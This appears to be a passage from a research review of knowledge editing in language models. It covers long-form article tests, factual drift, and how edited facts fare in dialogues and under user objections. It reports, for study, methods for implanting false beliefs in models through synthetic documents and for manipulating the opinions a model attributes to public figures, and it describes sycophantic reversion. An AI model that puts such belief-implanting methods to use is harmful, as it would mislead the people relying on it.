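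A separate DeBERTa classifier, trained on the labels with the highlighted sentences as extra examples, matched the human label 85 per cent of the time on held-out data ($\alpha$ = 0.8), compared with 72 per cent for GPT-4 with examples. The classifier is therefore the more reliable measure, although most of the published comparisons use the ratings.

### What the edits did to the articles

Rosati and colleagues tested constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and IKE on four models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They drew 100 records at random from each dataset. Each zsRE record gave two edits, one that replaces a true answer with a false one and one that does the reverse, so each combination of model and editor produced 300 pairs of articles. The models edited one fact at a time and wrote with random sampling, because greedy decoding gave much worse scores. The mean ratings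 for Llama-2-7B-chat were:

| Editor | Edit consistency, subject | Edit consistency, related | Factual consistency, subject | Factual consistency, related | Internal consistency, subject | Consistency between articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
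| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

ROME raises edit consistency from 2.2 to 5.4 in the article about the subject but lowers factual consistency from 3.5 to 1.9. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, this drop removes nearly two-thirds of the unedited model's factual consistency. Rosati and colleagues use the term factual drift for cases where the model changes true facts about the subject that the edit was not meant to change.

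They describe drift as a problem of ROME and MEMIT in particular, and according to the label classifier, articles from these two also contradicted more known facts than articles from the other editors. But in the table, factual consistency falls almost as far with fine-tuning, to 2.1. Fine-tuning looks harmless mainly on GPT-J, where it barely makes the edit. Edit consistency there goes from 1.3 to 1.5, and factual consistency from 2.3 to 2.1. MEND scores well on factual consistency on Llama-2-7B-chat for a similar reason, because its edits often fail. IKE is the only editor in the table that substantially raises edit consistency while leaving factual consistency about the same.

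The averages hide wide spreads. ROME's edit consistency is 5.4 ± 2.6. If the second number is a standard deviation, it is almost the largest possible, because ratings between 1 and 7 with a mean of 5.4 can't have a standard deviation above

$$\sqrt{(7-5.4)(5.4-1)} \approx 2.65.$$

Ratings reach that limit only if they are a mixture of ones and sevens, so most must be at the two ends of the scale, with roughly three articles in four adopting the new fact and one in four ignoring it. Ratings for factual consistency are less polarised, at 1.9 ± 1.4.

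With ROME, mean internal consistency drops modestly, from 6.9 to 6.4 within the subject articles and from 6.6 to 5.8 between the two articles. These scores are weak evidence either way, because the students and the graders both agreed poorly on contradictions. The scores also average over datasets with different results. On CounterFact alone, ROME lowers the two scores to 5.6 and 5.0, and fine-tuning lowers the first to 4.4.

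The unedited baseline is also suspect, because its scores for the two zsRE settings are identical in every column, although the edit is true in one setting and false in the other. An unedited model's article should fit the true statement better, so at least one of the two edit-consistency baselines is probably wrong. CounterFact doesn't have this problem, and ROME raises edit consistency on it from 1.2 to 5.6.

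Factual consistency also drops after editing when GPT-3.5 is the rater instead of DeBERTa. The unedited Llama-2-7B-chat scores 5.7 for its subject articles, compared with 3.3 after ROME, 3.2 after fine-tuning and 2.8 after MEMIT. GPT-3.5's ratings are well above DeBERTa's, so a single LEME rating means little unless it is compared with others from the same grader.

Rosati and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the new fact in its prompt, as a rough upper bound. It scored 5.2 for edit consistency in the subject article and 5.1 in the related one, where no editor on Llama-2-7B-chat exceeded 3.7. GPT-4 therefore carried the fact over to the related article far better, but the comparison isn't controlled, because GPT-4 was already a much more capable writer.

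### How well short scores predict the articles

The same edits also went through the short-query measures. On CounterFact, efficacy in per cent and edit consistency in the subject article compare as follows:

| Editor | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, article (1–7) | Llama-2-7B-chat, efficacy | Llama-2-7B-chat, article (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 84 | 2.8 | 97 | 5.6 |
| MEMIT | 78 | 1.8 | 98 | 5.5 |
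| MEND | 91 | 1.3 | 49 | 1.6 |
| IKE | 92 | 1.4 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1.1 | 31 | 5.9 |

On GPT-J, MEND passes the short query 91 per cent of the time, but its articles score only 1.3, compared with 1.1 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-chat passes only 31 per cent of the time but has the highest article score of all. One of its articles, about the British politician Tony Benn, suggests how this can happen. It uses the word "Boston" for all kinds of details, including the names of both his parents. This gives a grader plenty of evidence that Benn comes from Boston, but the average naturalness rating for fine-tuning on these edits was only 3.6.

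Rosati and colleagues computed Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between two sets of ranks, for each pair of short and long scores. Edit consistency correlated most weakly with efficacy (0.10), the measure it was meant to extend, followed by generalisation (0.13) and then locality and portability (both 0.17). A $\rho$ of 0.17 means that the ranking on one measure accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in the ranking on the other. Consistency between the articles correlated at 0.13 with portability and 0.12 with generalisation. Factual consistency and internal consistency had almost no correlation with any short score (−0.08 to 0.05).

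They suspect that the short-query measures capture superficial associations between words, while an article requires the edit to hold across much more text. Other causes probably contribute. Noisy ratings pull any correlation towards zero, which matters most for internal consistency. Short-query locality is between 94 and 99 per cent for ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2-7B-chat, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures. It also checks only other subjects, so it could differ from factual consistency even if both tests used short answers.

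These explanations don't fully explain the low correlation for edit consistency. The graders judge this quality better than the others, and both tests check for the same new fact. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that a correct next word is a weak predictor of whether the article that follows will be consistent with the edit.

### Updating a known fact and adding a new one

An edit replaces a fact only if the model already contained the old one. Rosati and colleagues checked this before editing and found that the model had the old fact for only 8 per cent of CounterFact edits on GPT-J and 18 per cent on Llama-2-7B-chat. For zsRE edits from true to false, the shares were 38 and 58 per cent. In most of the remaining cases, the model had neither the old fact nor the new one, so the edit added an answer.

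Edit consistency was slightly lower when edits replaced a known fact than when they added a new one, but factual consistency was higher. The researchers suggest that a model that lacks the old fact may also lack the facts surrounding it. If so, part of the low factual consistency after additions comes from knowledge that was already missing before the edit.

Some edits also had nothing to change, because Llama-2-7B-chat already gave the "new" answer in 58 per cent of the zsRE corrections and 24 per cent of the edits towards a false answer. Articles in these cases score higher on edit consistency, whatever the editor did. The differences between types of edit were too small to alter the overall comparison of editors' articles. The type of edit affected short-query scores more, and the success of fine-tuning was up to 40 points higher where the edited fact was already true.

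### Kinds of error

To see what goes wrong, Rosati and colleagues read 200 outputs from CounterFact edits, choosing the 20 with the lowest automatic ratings for each editor on GPT-J and Llama-2-7B-chat. The sample therefore illustrates kinds of error but can't be used to estimate how often edited models make them.

Some articles contradict themselves almost immediately. After a MEMIT edit that changes the iPod's creator to Nintendo, Llama-2-7B-chat connects the device with Nintendo and in the next sentence credits it to Apple. The model can also write articles that are each coherent but contradict each other. With IKE, its article about the writer Paul Guimard says the author Benoîte Groult is his cousin, while its article about Groult says the two are married.

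In entity drift, the article shifts from the edited subject to something else. After a MEMIT edit moves Milan to Japan, the article begins by calling Milan the country's capital, then describes the legislature and governor of Tokyo and stops mentioning Milan. The new location seems to have triggered the usual content about Japan's capital. A name can also change while the topic stays the same, as when an article about a French actor called Delon starts calling him Deloy and then Deloyg.

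An edit can change facts that don't depend on it. When MEMIT moves the birthplace of the actress Jeanne Moreau to Poland, GPT-J's related article describes her teacher, Denis d'Inès, as born in Krakow to a Polish sculptor. In a related failure, the edit creates a second person. After MEMIT changes Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the subject article describes a Russian-born cosplayer from 1985, while the related article still mentions the original Guimard as a fellow writer. This edit would pass a short query about where Guimard was born.

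Unlike other editing methods, in-context editing can fail because the model refuses the instruction. Given an edit that changes where a Florida river flows, GPT-4 rejects it in one of two articles because the new destination is in Australia, but accepts it in the other.

The highly rated outputs also contain errors. One example that Rosati and colleagues present as a good edit changes the philosopher Martin Buber's birthplace to Bangalore. The fine-tuned model's article places his later career in "aloreore Israel" and puts a stray "ore" in his year of birth. The article still received a high overall rating, which is consistent with the graders' poor agreement with people on naturalness.

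### Is some of the drift correct?

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is no longer in France, and a good article should reflect that. Rosati and colleagues accept that drift can be desirable for this reason, but their survey still penalises it. Its instructions illustrate poor factual consistency with a subject article that places the tower in "Rome, Italy", contradicting the old fact that it is in France.

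The same conflict affects the related article. The survey uses a text that puts the Champ de Mars in Rome, near the tower, as its example of good edit consistency, but it also uses a text that puts the park in Rome as its example of poor factual consistency. An article could meet both standards by leaving the park in Paris and not mentioning the tower, but the prompt calls for nearby landmarks. Some loss of factual consistency is therefore built into the test whenever the edit has consequences for other facts.

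It can't account for everything, though. The human-written articles adopt the edits and still keep most of the known facts. In one example that the writers received as a guide, the edit changes the musician Olu Dara's genre to opera. The article describes him as both an opera singer and a jazz musician, and keeps his birthplace, his trumpet and his son, the rapper Nas. The writers could see the true values and had only 12 edits to handle, so their articles show that low drift is possible, but not how low a model's drift should be.

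The zsRE corrections offer a better test. An edit that replaces a false answer with a true one can't make another true fact false, so any loss of factual consistency there is damage. The ratings for Llama-2-7B-chat's subject articles were:

| Editor | CounterFact, edit to a false fact | zsRE, edit to a false fact | zsRE, edit to a true fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| IKE | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
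| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| MEND | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| ROME | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| MEMIT | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

On zsRE, ROME lowers factual consistency by 0.8 points even when the edit is true, and by 1.3 points when the same records are given a false target. If ROME does the same damage in both cases, only about 0.5 of the 1.3 points could be a correct consequence of the false fact. This estimate is rough because a false edit may also do more damage than a true one, but it suggests that the editing method causes most of ROME's drift. MEMIT and fine-tuning lower consistency by 0.7 and 0.6 points on true edits.

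The objection is stronger for the related articles. ROME lowers their factual consistency from 4.1 to 3.2 when the zsRE edit is false, but raises it to 4.5 when the edit is true. The average damage thus seems confined to text about the edited subject, and the drift in text about related subjects may be largely what a writer would produce to stay consistent with the edit.

A cleaner test would first sort the known facts into those that should change with the edit and those that should not. LEME doesn't make this distinction, and it tests only one neighbour per edit. Rosati and colleagues suggest RippleEdits, a set of short questions about the consequences of edits, as a possible starting point.

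### Paragraph-length tests since LEME

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LEME on newer models, so the direct evidence on factual drift in articles still comes from GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Several later tests share some of LEME's aims.

*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design. It uses "How" questions that call for step-by-step instructions. For instance, after an edit that makes Ford the manufacturer of the Porsche Panamera, the model has to explain how to book a maintenance service for one. The benchmark has 1,830 false edits based on CounterFact and 1,762 edits based on real changes to Wikipedia. People and a language model rate the instructions from 1 to 7 for whether they make logical sense, agree with the new fact, avoid contradictions and cover the question fully.

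Li and colleagues report that even editors with excellent token-level scores leave much room for improvement in these ratings. They also built a token-level test that lies between a short query and free writing. GPT-4 writes the instructions from the old fact, the researchers cut them off just before the old object first appears, and the edited model passes if it finds the new object more probable at that point. The preceding text assumes the old fact, so an edit has to withstand some pressure. On the false edits with Llama 3, the scores in per cent were:

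| Editor | Short query | Inside instructions | Neighbouring facts preserved inside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.3 | 9.2 | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 8.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.7 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 58.9 | 92.1 |
| New fact in the prompt | 92.3 | 77.0 | 56.5 |

MEMIT and ROME score almost the same on the short query but differ by more than 30 points inside the instructions. Fine-tuning holds up best in the instructions, but it also puts the new object into instructions about neighbouring subjects, where the old object was correct. The results support LEME's finding, on a somewhat newer model, that editors with similar short-query scores can behave very differently in longer text. They don't show what the model would write by itself, because GPT-4 supplied the text before the test point.

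Researchers also test editing with longer targets on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical sentences. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) use it in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* to study which layer of a model to edit. In their example of a long edit, the prompt introduces Eleanor Arnason as a science fiction writer, and the target is a full sentence about her best-known novel and its awards. They ran 270 test edits with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

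With the layer that ROME's own localisation method selects, the edited models predicted 69, 88 and 68 per cent of the target tokens respectively. A layer chosen by Datta and colleagues' gradient-based method raised this to 75, 96 and 81 per cent. Even the best single layer, found by trying them all, reached only 83 per cent on GPT-2 XL and 85 on Gemma3-12B, whereas the best layers for zsRE's short answers gave 99.9 and 97.6 per cent. LLaMA2-7B, however, reached 99 per cent on WikiBio. Longer targets are harder for some models, and a newer, larger model isn't necessarily better at them.

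Datta and colleagues call this long-form editing, in which a model must maintain the new fact throughout a text such as a full biography. But they score it under teacher forcing, and even then, at 81 per cent accuracy, the model gets about one token in five wrong. Only their *n*-gram entropy score is based on text the model writes itself.

Their locality score for WikiBio is more relevant to drift. It measures the share of tokens that the model predicts as it did before the edit, on prompts that seem, from their name ("relation-specificity"), to concern other relations of the subject. With the usual choice of layer, the score was 65 per cent on Gemma3-12B after R-ROME. On GPT-2 XL, it was 57 per cent after R-ROME and 29 per cent after plain ROME. A changed token may reflect different wording rather than a different fact, so these scores can't be converted into LEME's ratings, but they make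 it unlikely that collateral change disappeared with the Llama-2 generation.

Entropy is still commonly used, although Rosati and colleagues found that it had a correlation of −0.57 with human ratings of naturalness, so raters tended to find texts with more varied word sequences *less* natural. The older TF-IDF score for consistency had a correlation of 0.06 with factual consistency. Both figures come from the same small survey, but it is one of the few checks of either measure against human ratings. *ThinkEval* (2025) still lists the TF-IDF score among CounterFact's standard metrics. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses entropy on 64-token continuations to check models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, and reports no systematic decline in fluency after as many as 2,000 simultaneous edits. This is evidence that the edited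 models did not collapse into repetition, but the article about Deloyg could pass the same check.

Other recent tests ask the model to justify its answer, where the old fact could easily resurface. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) asks edited medical models for a rationale, measures its word overlap with a reference explanation, and has a judging model grade the reasoning. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) edits the opinions that a model attributes to public figures and grades its free-text answers from 0 to 2. An answer gets 2 if it states the new opinion and backs it with consistent evidence, and 0 if it gives no clear sign of the new opinion. It gets 1 if it states the new opinion and stops, or if it opens with the new opinion and then presents evidence against it. The average score therefore can't distinguish a model that contradicts its edit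 from one that states the new opinion without support.

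## Does an edited fact survive a conversation?

A person talking to an edited model chooses the topics and can object to the answers. The whole conversation also stays in the model's input, so a fact the model recalls in one turn can change what it writes in the next. Ma and colleagues tested edited models in free conversations, and then with scripted text placed before a single query.

### Fifty conversations with GPT-4

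They studied 50 false edits, based on facts from MQuAKE, that MEMIT had successfully made in Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 played the user for up to five turns. Its instructions give the example of an edit that changes Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. In this example, GPT-4 first asks what Jordan is famous for, and stops if the model still gives the old answer. Otherwise it asks about closely related topics, such as whether the model has heard of "the king of basketball", then asks again which sport Jordan played.

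Human annotators then checked each dialogue for confusion and hallucination. Confusion meant that the model returned to the old fact, rejected the new one, or denied something it had written earlier. Hallucination meant false statements about the edited fact or anything else.

In 38 per cent of the dialogues, the model first gave the new answer, then took it back and returned to the old one. In another 22 per cent, it took back the new answer without settling on either. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. The edited model at first accepted Dawkins as the author. When the conversation turned to Dawkins himself, the model correctly recalled that he is a biologist, then went back to naming King as the author. The edit had not changed what the model wrote about Dawkins, which conflicted with the new claim that he wrote *Misery*.

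The annotators found hallucinations in 78 per cent of the dialogues. In one, the model claimed that the United Kingdom borders China "across the Pacific Ocean". In 16 per cent of the dialogues, it described something real as fictional. For example, it said the actress Ellie Kemper was a character played by Elizabeth Banks.

The figures for confusion don't add up. If 38 per cent of the dialogues ended in the old answer and 22 per cent in neither, 40 per cent should be free of confusion, but Ma and colleagues give 36 per cent, a difference of two dialogues. A likely explanation is that the annotators' criteria include a third kind of confusion, in which the model denies its own earlier output, and two dialogues may have shown only that, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

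In Ma and colleagues' test, the model hallucinated in about the same share of dialogues whether or not it was confused, so their counts don't support their suggestion that a confused model makes things up to support its confusion or to avoid answering. They report that, of the 36 per cent of dialogues without confusion, "only 8%" were also free of hallucination. This must mean 8 per cent of all 50 dialogues, because 8 per cent of 18 isn't a whole number. So 4 of the 18 dialogues without confusion had no hallucinations and the other 14, or 78 per cent, did. Hallucinations occurred in 39 dialogues overall, which leaves 25 among the 32 dialogues with confusion, also 78 per cent.

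Ma and colleagues also did not run the same 50 conversations with the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the hallucination the edits caused. They show only one conversation with the unedited model, about *Misery*, in which it sticks to the correct author when the user expresses doubt. Llama-2-7B-chat is a small model from 2023 and may well have made many of the same mistakes without an edit.

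GPT-4 was also not a typical user, because it was told to induce contradictions while behaving like one. In the Jordan example, its closing question offers the old answer as one of two options. The 38 per cent is therefore how often the model reverted under deliberate probing. With 50 dialogues, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of about 26 to 52 per cent. A model can also revert when the edit is true. In another published dialogue, the edit updates an outdated fact, and the model still returns to the outdated version after several turns.

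### Scripted dialogues before the query

Because free conversations differ, Ma and colleagues also built a test that gives every editor the same text. It uses 2,000 CounterFact records and one edit at a time, again in Llama-2-7B-chat. The model reads a dialogue it didn't write and then answers one query.

To create a simulated dialogue, another language model, Vicuna-33B, turns the subject's Wikipedia profile into a conversation of three to five turns, each with about 20 words from the user and 60 from the assistant. A noisy dialogue also includes an excerpt from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about practical tasks such as booking hotels. In the published example, the edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The dialogue describes the dictionary without using the word "Persian", but it mentions the University of Tehran Press, so the conversation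 still contains evidence for the old fact.

The query takes one of three forms. The direct prompt is the one from the benchmark, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". A cloze puts a blank in the middle of a longer sentence about the dictionary, and the model has to fill it. The third form replaces the subject with a pronoun, as in "The language of it is". The model generates freely, and the edit passes if the new answer appears in its first sentence. The scores in per cent were:

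| Text before the query | Query | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| None | Cloze | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Simulated dialogue | Direct | 56.7 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 93.6 |
| Simulated dialogue | Cloze | 33.2 | 51.0 | 0.6 | 79.4 |
| Simulated dialogue | Pronoun | 27.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 | 89.5 |
| Noisy dialogue | Direct | 58.1 | 80.5 | 48.8 | 93.4 |
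| Noisy dialogue | Cloze | 33.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 | 76.1 |
| Noisy dialogue | Pronoun | 24.9 | 41.9 | 6.6 | 88.1 |
| User's objection | Repeated question | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

The dialogue alone lowers MEMIT's score by 18 points, and the cloze alone lowers it by 26. Together they lower it by 49. The hotel clip makes almost no difference. When a Wikipedia passage replaces the dialogue, MEMIT scores 81.2 per cent on the direct prompt, nearly the same as with the dialogue. So the conversational format itself does little harm, and the related content and the wording of the query matter more. For ROME, the dialogue lowers the score more than the cloze does.

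SERAC fails on clozes even without a dialogue, because its classifier doesn't label them as questions about the edit. IKE does best on the cloze and after every dialogue, presumably because the new fact is in the prompt.

Pronouns are hard for ROME and MEMIT, which tie the edit to the subject's name. Ma and colleagues had the ROME-edited model first replace the pronoun with the name. On a subset of 1,000 records, this raised its score after a Wikipedia passage from 21.0 to 36.8 per cent. When a separate model, GLM-4, first identified which fact the query was about, the score rose to 67.0 per cent. Many of the edits that seemed lost were therefore still in the weights, but the pronoun query had failed to retrieve them.

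When an edit fails, the model usually doesn't return to the old fact. After a simulated dialogue and a pronoun query, the MEMIT-edited model failed to give the new answer in 55.3 per cent of cases, but it gave the old one in only 15.4 per cent. KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, provides a rough comparison. Its edits succeeded in only 2.3 per cent of cases, so a KN-edited model should behave much like an unedited one. On the same test, it gave the old answer in 36.1 per cent of cases. This suggests that MEMIT suppresses the old fact in many cases where it fails to produce the new one.

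The scoring rule searches for the new answer but ignores negation, so a reply that says the dictionary is "not in Russian" would count as a success. The rule also discards everything after the first sentence, so it can't detect a model that gives the new answer and then takes it back, as in the *Misery* dialogue.

MEMIT's 81.6 per cent is also one of its better results. On zsRE, a simulated dialogue lowered its score on the direct prompt from 92.5 to 31.0 per cent, and on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, its CounterFact score fell from 85.8 to 51.8. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduces CoRE, an editor designed for this problem. It helps the model attend less to distracting words in the preceding text and more to words that help it recall the edit.

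Edits may fail even more often in real conversations, because people talk about well-known things. Ma and colleagues measured popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia views, its number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between subject and object. Popular facts were almost as easy to edit as obscure ones when tested with the direct prompt, but on reworded prompts, ROME's success for the most popular facts was 9 to 21 points below its average, depending on the measure, and MEMIT's was 7 to 13 points below. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically get hundreds or a few thousand views a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets often get tens of thousands.

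### When the user objects

The last row of the table comes from a test with two scripted objections. Both begin with the prompt and the new answer, as if the model had just given it. In one, the user says this can't be right and the answer is clearly something else. In the other, the user states the old fact and asks, "Am I right?" The script then supplies the model's reply, which agrees and apologises, before repeating the question.

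After one objection, MEMIT falls to 24.2 per cent and IKE to 1.3. With IKE, the old answer appears in 49.3 per cent of replies, almost the same as with KN (49.1), so the objection leaves the in-context edit with no visible effect. FT-M, the form of fine-tuning that Yang and colleagues also tested, scored between 85 and 91 per cent after a Wikipedia passage, with direct or pronoun queries, but only 7.1 per cent after an objection. An edit can therefore survive related text without surviving an objection.

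These scores are hard to interpret. The first script states that the new answer is wrong, and a cooperative model may accept the user's claim. The second includes a concession that the new answer is wrong, so a model that continues the text consistently will give the old one. Ma and colleagues give one score for both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reuses the two objections as separate measures, which at least shows whether a model reverts after the user's objection or after a scripted concession.

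Whether an edit should survive a user's objection depends partly on whether the edit is true. CounterFact edits are false, so a user who objects to one is right, and a model that changes its answer has corrected an error. A model that never changed its answer would also be hard to correct after a mistaken or malicious edit. But editing is usually meant to install a true fact, and then the objection may come from a user whose information is out of date. Ma and colleagues tested this case in GPT-J, using real changes between 2021 and 2023. After the objection, MEMIT kept 42.7 per cent of the updates, ROME 46.3 per cent and IKE 2.1 per cent. Changing the answer is clearly a failure here, although GPT-J isn't a chat model and may simply have been continuing the text of the dialogue.

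A reasonable standard is that an edited fact should be about as firm as the model's other facts. If Llama-2-7B-chat also abandons half of its unedited facts when a user calls them impossible, much of the loss comes from the model's tendency to agree with users rather than from the edit. Researchers could easily test this by taking facts that the unedited model answers correctly, applying the same two scripts with a false alternative, and counting how many survive. Ma and colleagues don't report such a test, and the single unedited *Misery* dialogue can't replace it. The 24.2 per cent therefore shows that edits are fragile under pressure, but it doesn't establish whether they are more fragile than ordinary knowledge.

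In one of their proposed remedies, the edited model first extracts the fact that the input asks about, then answers with that extraction added to the prompt. With this method, ROME's score after an objection rose from 16.9 to 75.5 per cent. The instructions for the extraction step include one of the objections as a worked example, with the bare question as the correct output, so they teach the model to disregard the user's doubts. That helps if the edit is true and the user is mistaken, but it also makes it harder for a user to correct a bad edit.

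### Later multi-turn tests

Few later studies test edited models over several turns, and none appears to repeat the open-ended dialogue experiment on newer models. Most repeatedly challenge the model's answer instead of approaching the fact through related topics.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used true edits in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They collected questions that each of three models had answered wrongly, corrected about 2,000 answers per model, and then challenged the corrected answers for up to ten turns with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." On Llama2-7B, every editing method's score dropped sharply over the turns. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed fairly high and almost level. In-context editing and GRACE had the best scores before any challenge but did poorly afterward. This suggests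 that Ma and colleagues' results for ROME and MEMIT depend partly on their choice of Llama-2. However, the score is the share of turns in which the model answers "Yes" when asked to confirm the correction, so a model that says "Yes" too readily would look robust.

*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* finds the opposite for ROME on a closely related model. The edits here reverse a public figure's stance and include invented evidence for the new one. In a three-turn test on 200 examples, the user asks for the stance, objects that the opposite is widely known, and then repeats the objection in other words. The mean scores on the paper's scale of 0 to 2, where 0 now means giving up the new stance, were:

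| Model | Editor | Question | First objection | Second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ROME | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FT-M | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | FT-M | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

On Llama 3.1, almost every edit was gone by the third turn. The paper suggests that this happened because the edits were made with single, neutral questions and because chat models tend to agree with insistent users (sycophancy). Sycophancy would affect unedited facts as well, but this test also didn't include any for comparison. Several differences may explain why Huang and colleagues got a different result. Their edits were true, and their challenge didn't supply a competing answer. In the opinion test, the edits were false and the user stated the real position, which the researchers had checked the model had learned. A model can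 also back down more easily in a free-text reply than in answer to a yes-or-no question.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the hardest opponent so far. They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the edited fact for four turns and point out contradictions. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as a claim that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often abandoned it. AlphaEdit failed too, but the debate can't fully explain that failure, because AlphaEdit had done badly even without any pressure and the researchers had split a description of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits to suit it.

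Their third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. These models mostly kept the fact throughout the debate, and often tried to convince Claude that it was mistaken. The exceptions were mainly facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An edit can therefore survive a determined opponent, but training on 40,000 documents for one fact is a far larger intervention than changing a few weight matrices.

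*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to make a model hold facts supplied in the prompt just as firmly. It trains the model on 200 to 500 synthetic documents for each of many facts, placing the relevant fact before each document so that the model learns to treat whatever appears there as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still did not maintain the facts when challenged over several turns.

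## Why do edited models contradict themselves or return to the old fact?

An edited model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then in Paris two sentences later, has both contradicted itself and returned to the old fact. The two failures can also occur separately. A model that answers "Paris" from the start returns to the old fact without contradicting itself. The two articles about Benoîte Groult contradict each other, since the first calls her Paul Guimard's cousin and the second calls her his wife, but this is not a return to the old fact because the edit did not concern their relationship.

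Researchers have proposed four explanations: the old fact is still in the weights, the edit changed one answer and little else, the surrounding facts still point to the old answer, and the editor never trained the model on text the model itself generated. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### The old fact is still in the weights

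*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes before it. The paper tests three kinds of text, which for an edit changing the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump are a Wikipedia summary of Biden, his name repeated several times, and the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

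On CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited models gave the old answer in the following percentages of cases, although every editor listed had an efficacy above 98 per cent:

| Editor | Summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question with the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
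| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the cases in which the old answer came back. They did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, however, so its high rates show that the same texts also bring back the old answer after edits with a method they were not chosen for.

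At each token position, every layer of the model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the vector at the last position determines the next token. To find where the old answer comes from, researchers ran the edited model on the plain prompt and again with the added text, then copied the vector at one position and layer from the second run into the first. Copying the vector at the last token of the subject in the early layers lowered the probability of the new answer. Copying it at the last token of the prompt in the later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one.

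They then used the logit lens, which converts vectors from inside the network into word probabilities. The added text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the subject's position, but the old answer did not overtake it there. The old answer entered later, through certain attention heads, which are parallel channels within a layer that carry information from one token position to another. Setting the output of these heads to zero lowered the old answer's average probability from 57 to 36 per cent in the ROME-edited Llama model and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent. The old answer stayed ahead in all six combinations of model and editor, so these heads account for only part of the reversion.

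The attention heads may simply be copying "Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights, since the added texts name the old answer and attention heads can copy words. A control could put a third politician's name in the added text. If the model then gave that name as often as it gave "Biden", that would be evidence of copying, not of a surviving fact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoid this problem because their prompts don't contain the old answer. They look for a small set of weights that keeps an edit in place. They multiply the edited weight matrix $\hat{W}$ element by element with a mask $K$ of zeros and ones, and the result, $\hat{W} \odot K$, removes the weights where $K$ is zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the old answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and changing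 the model's other output as little as possible.

They repeated this for ROME and MEMIT on three models, with masks that removed between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer. On edits that the mask had not been trained on, it made the old answer more probable than the new one again in 68 to 82 per cent of cases. The masked model's most probable token matched the original model's in 60 to 78 per cent of cases. A single mask can't contain the answers to hundreds of unseen questions, so the network must still have held most of the old facts.

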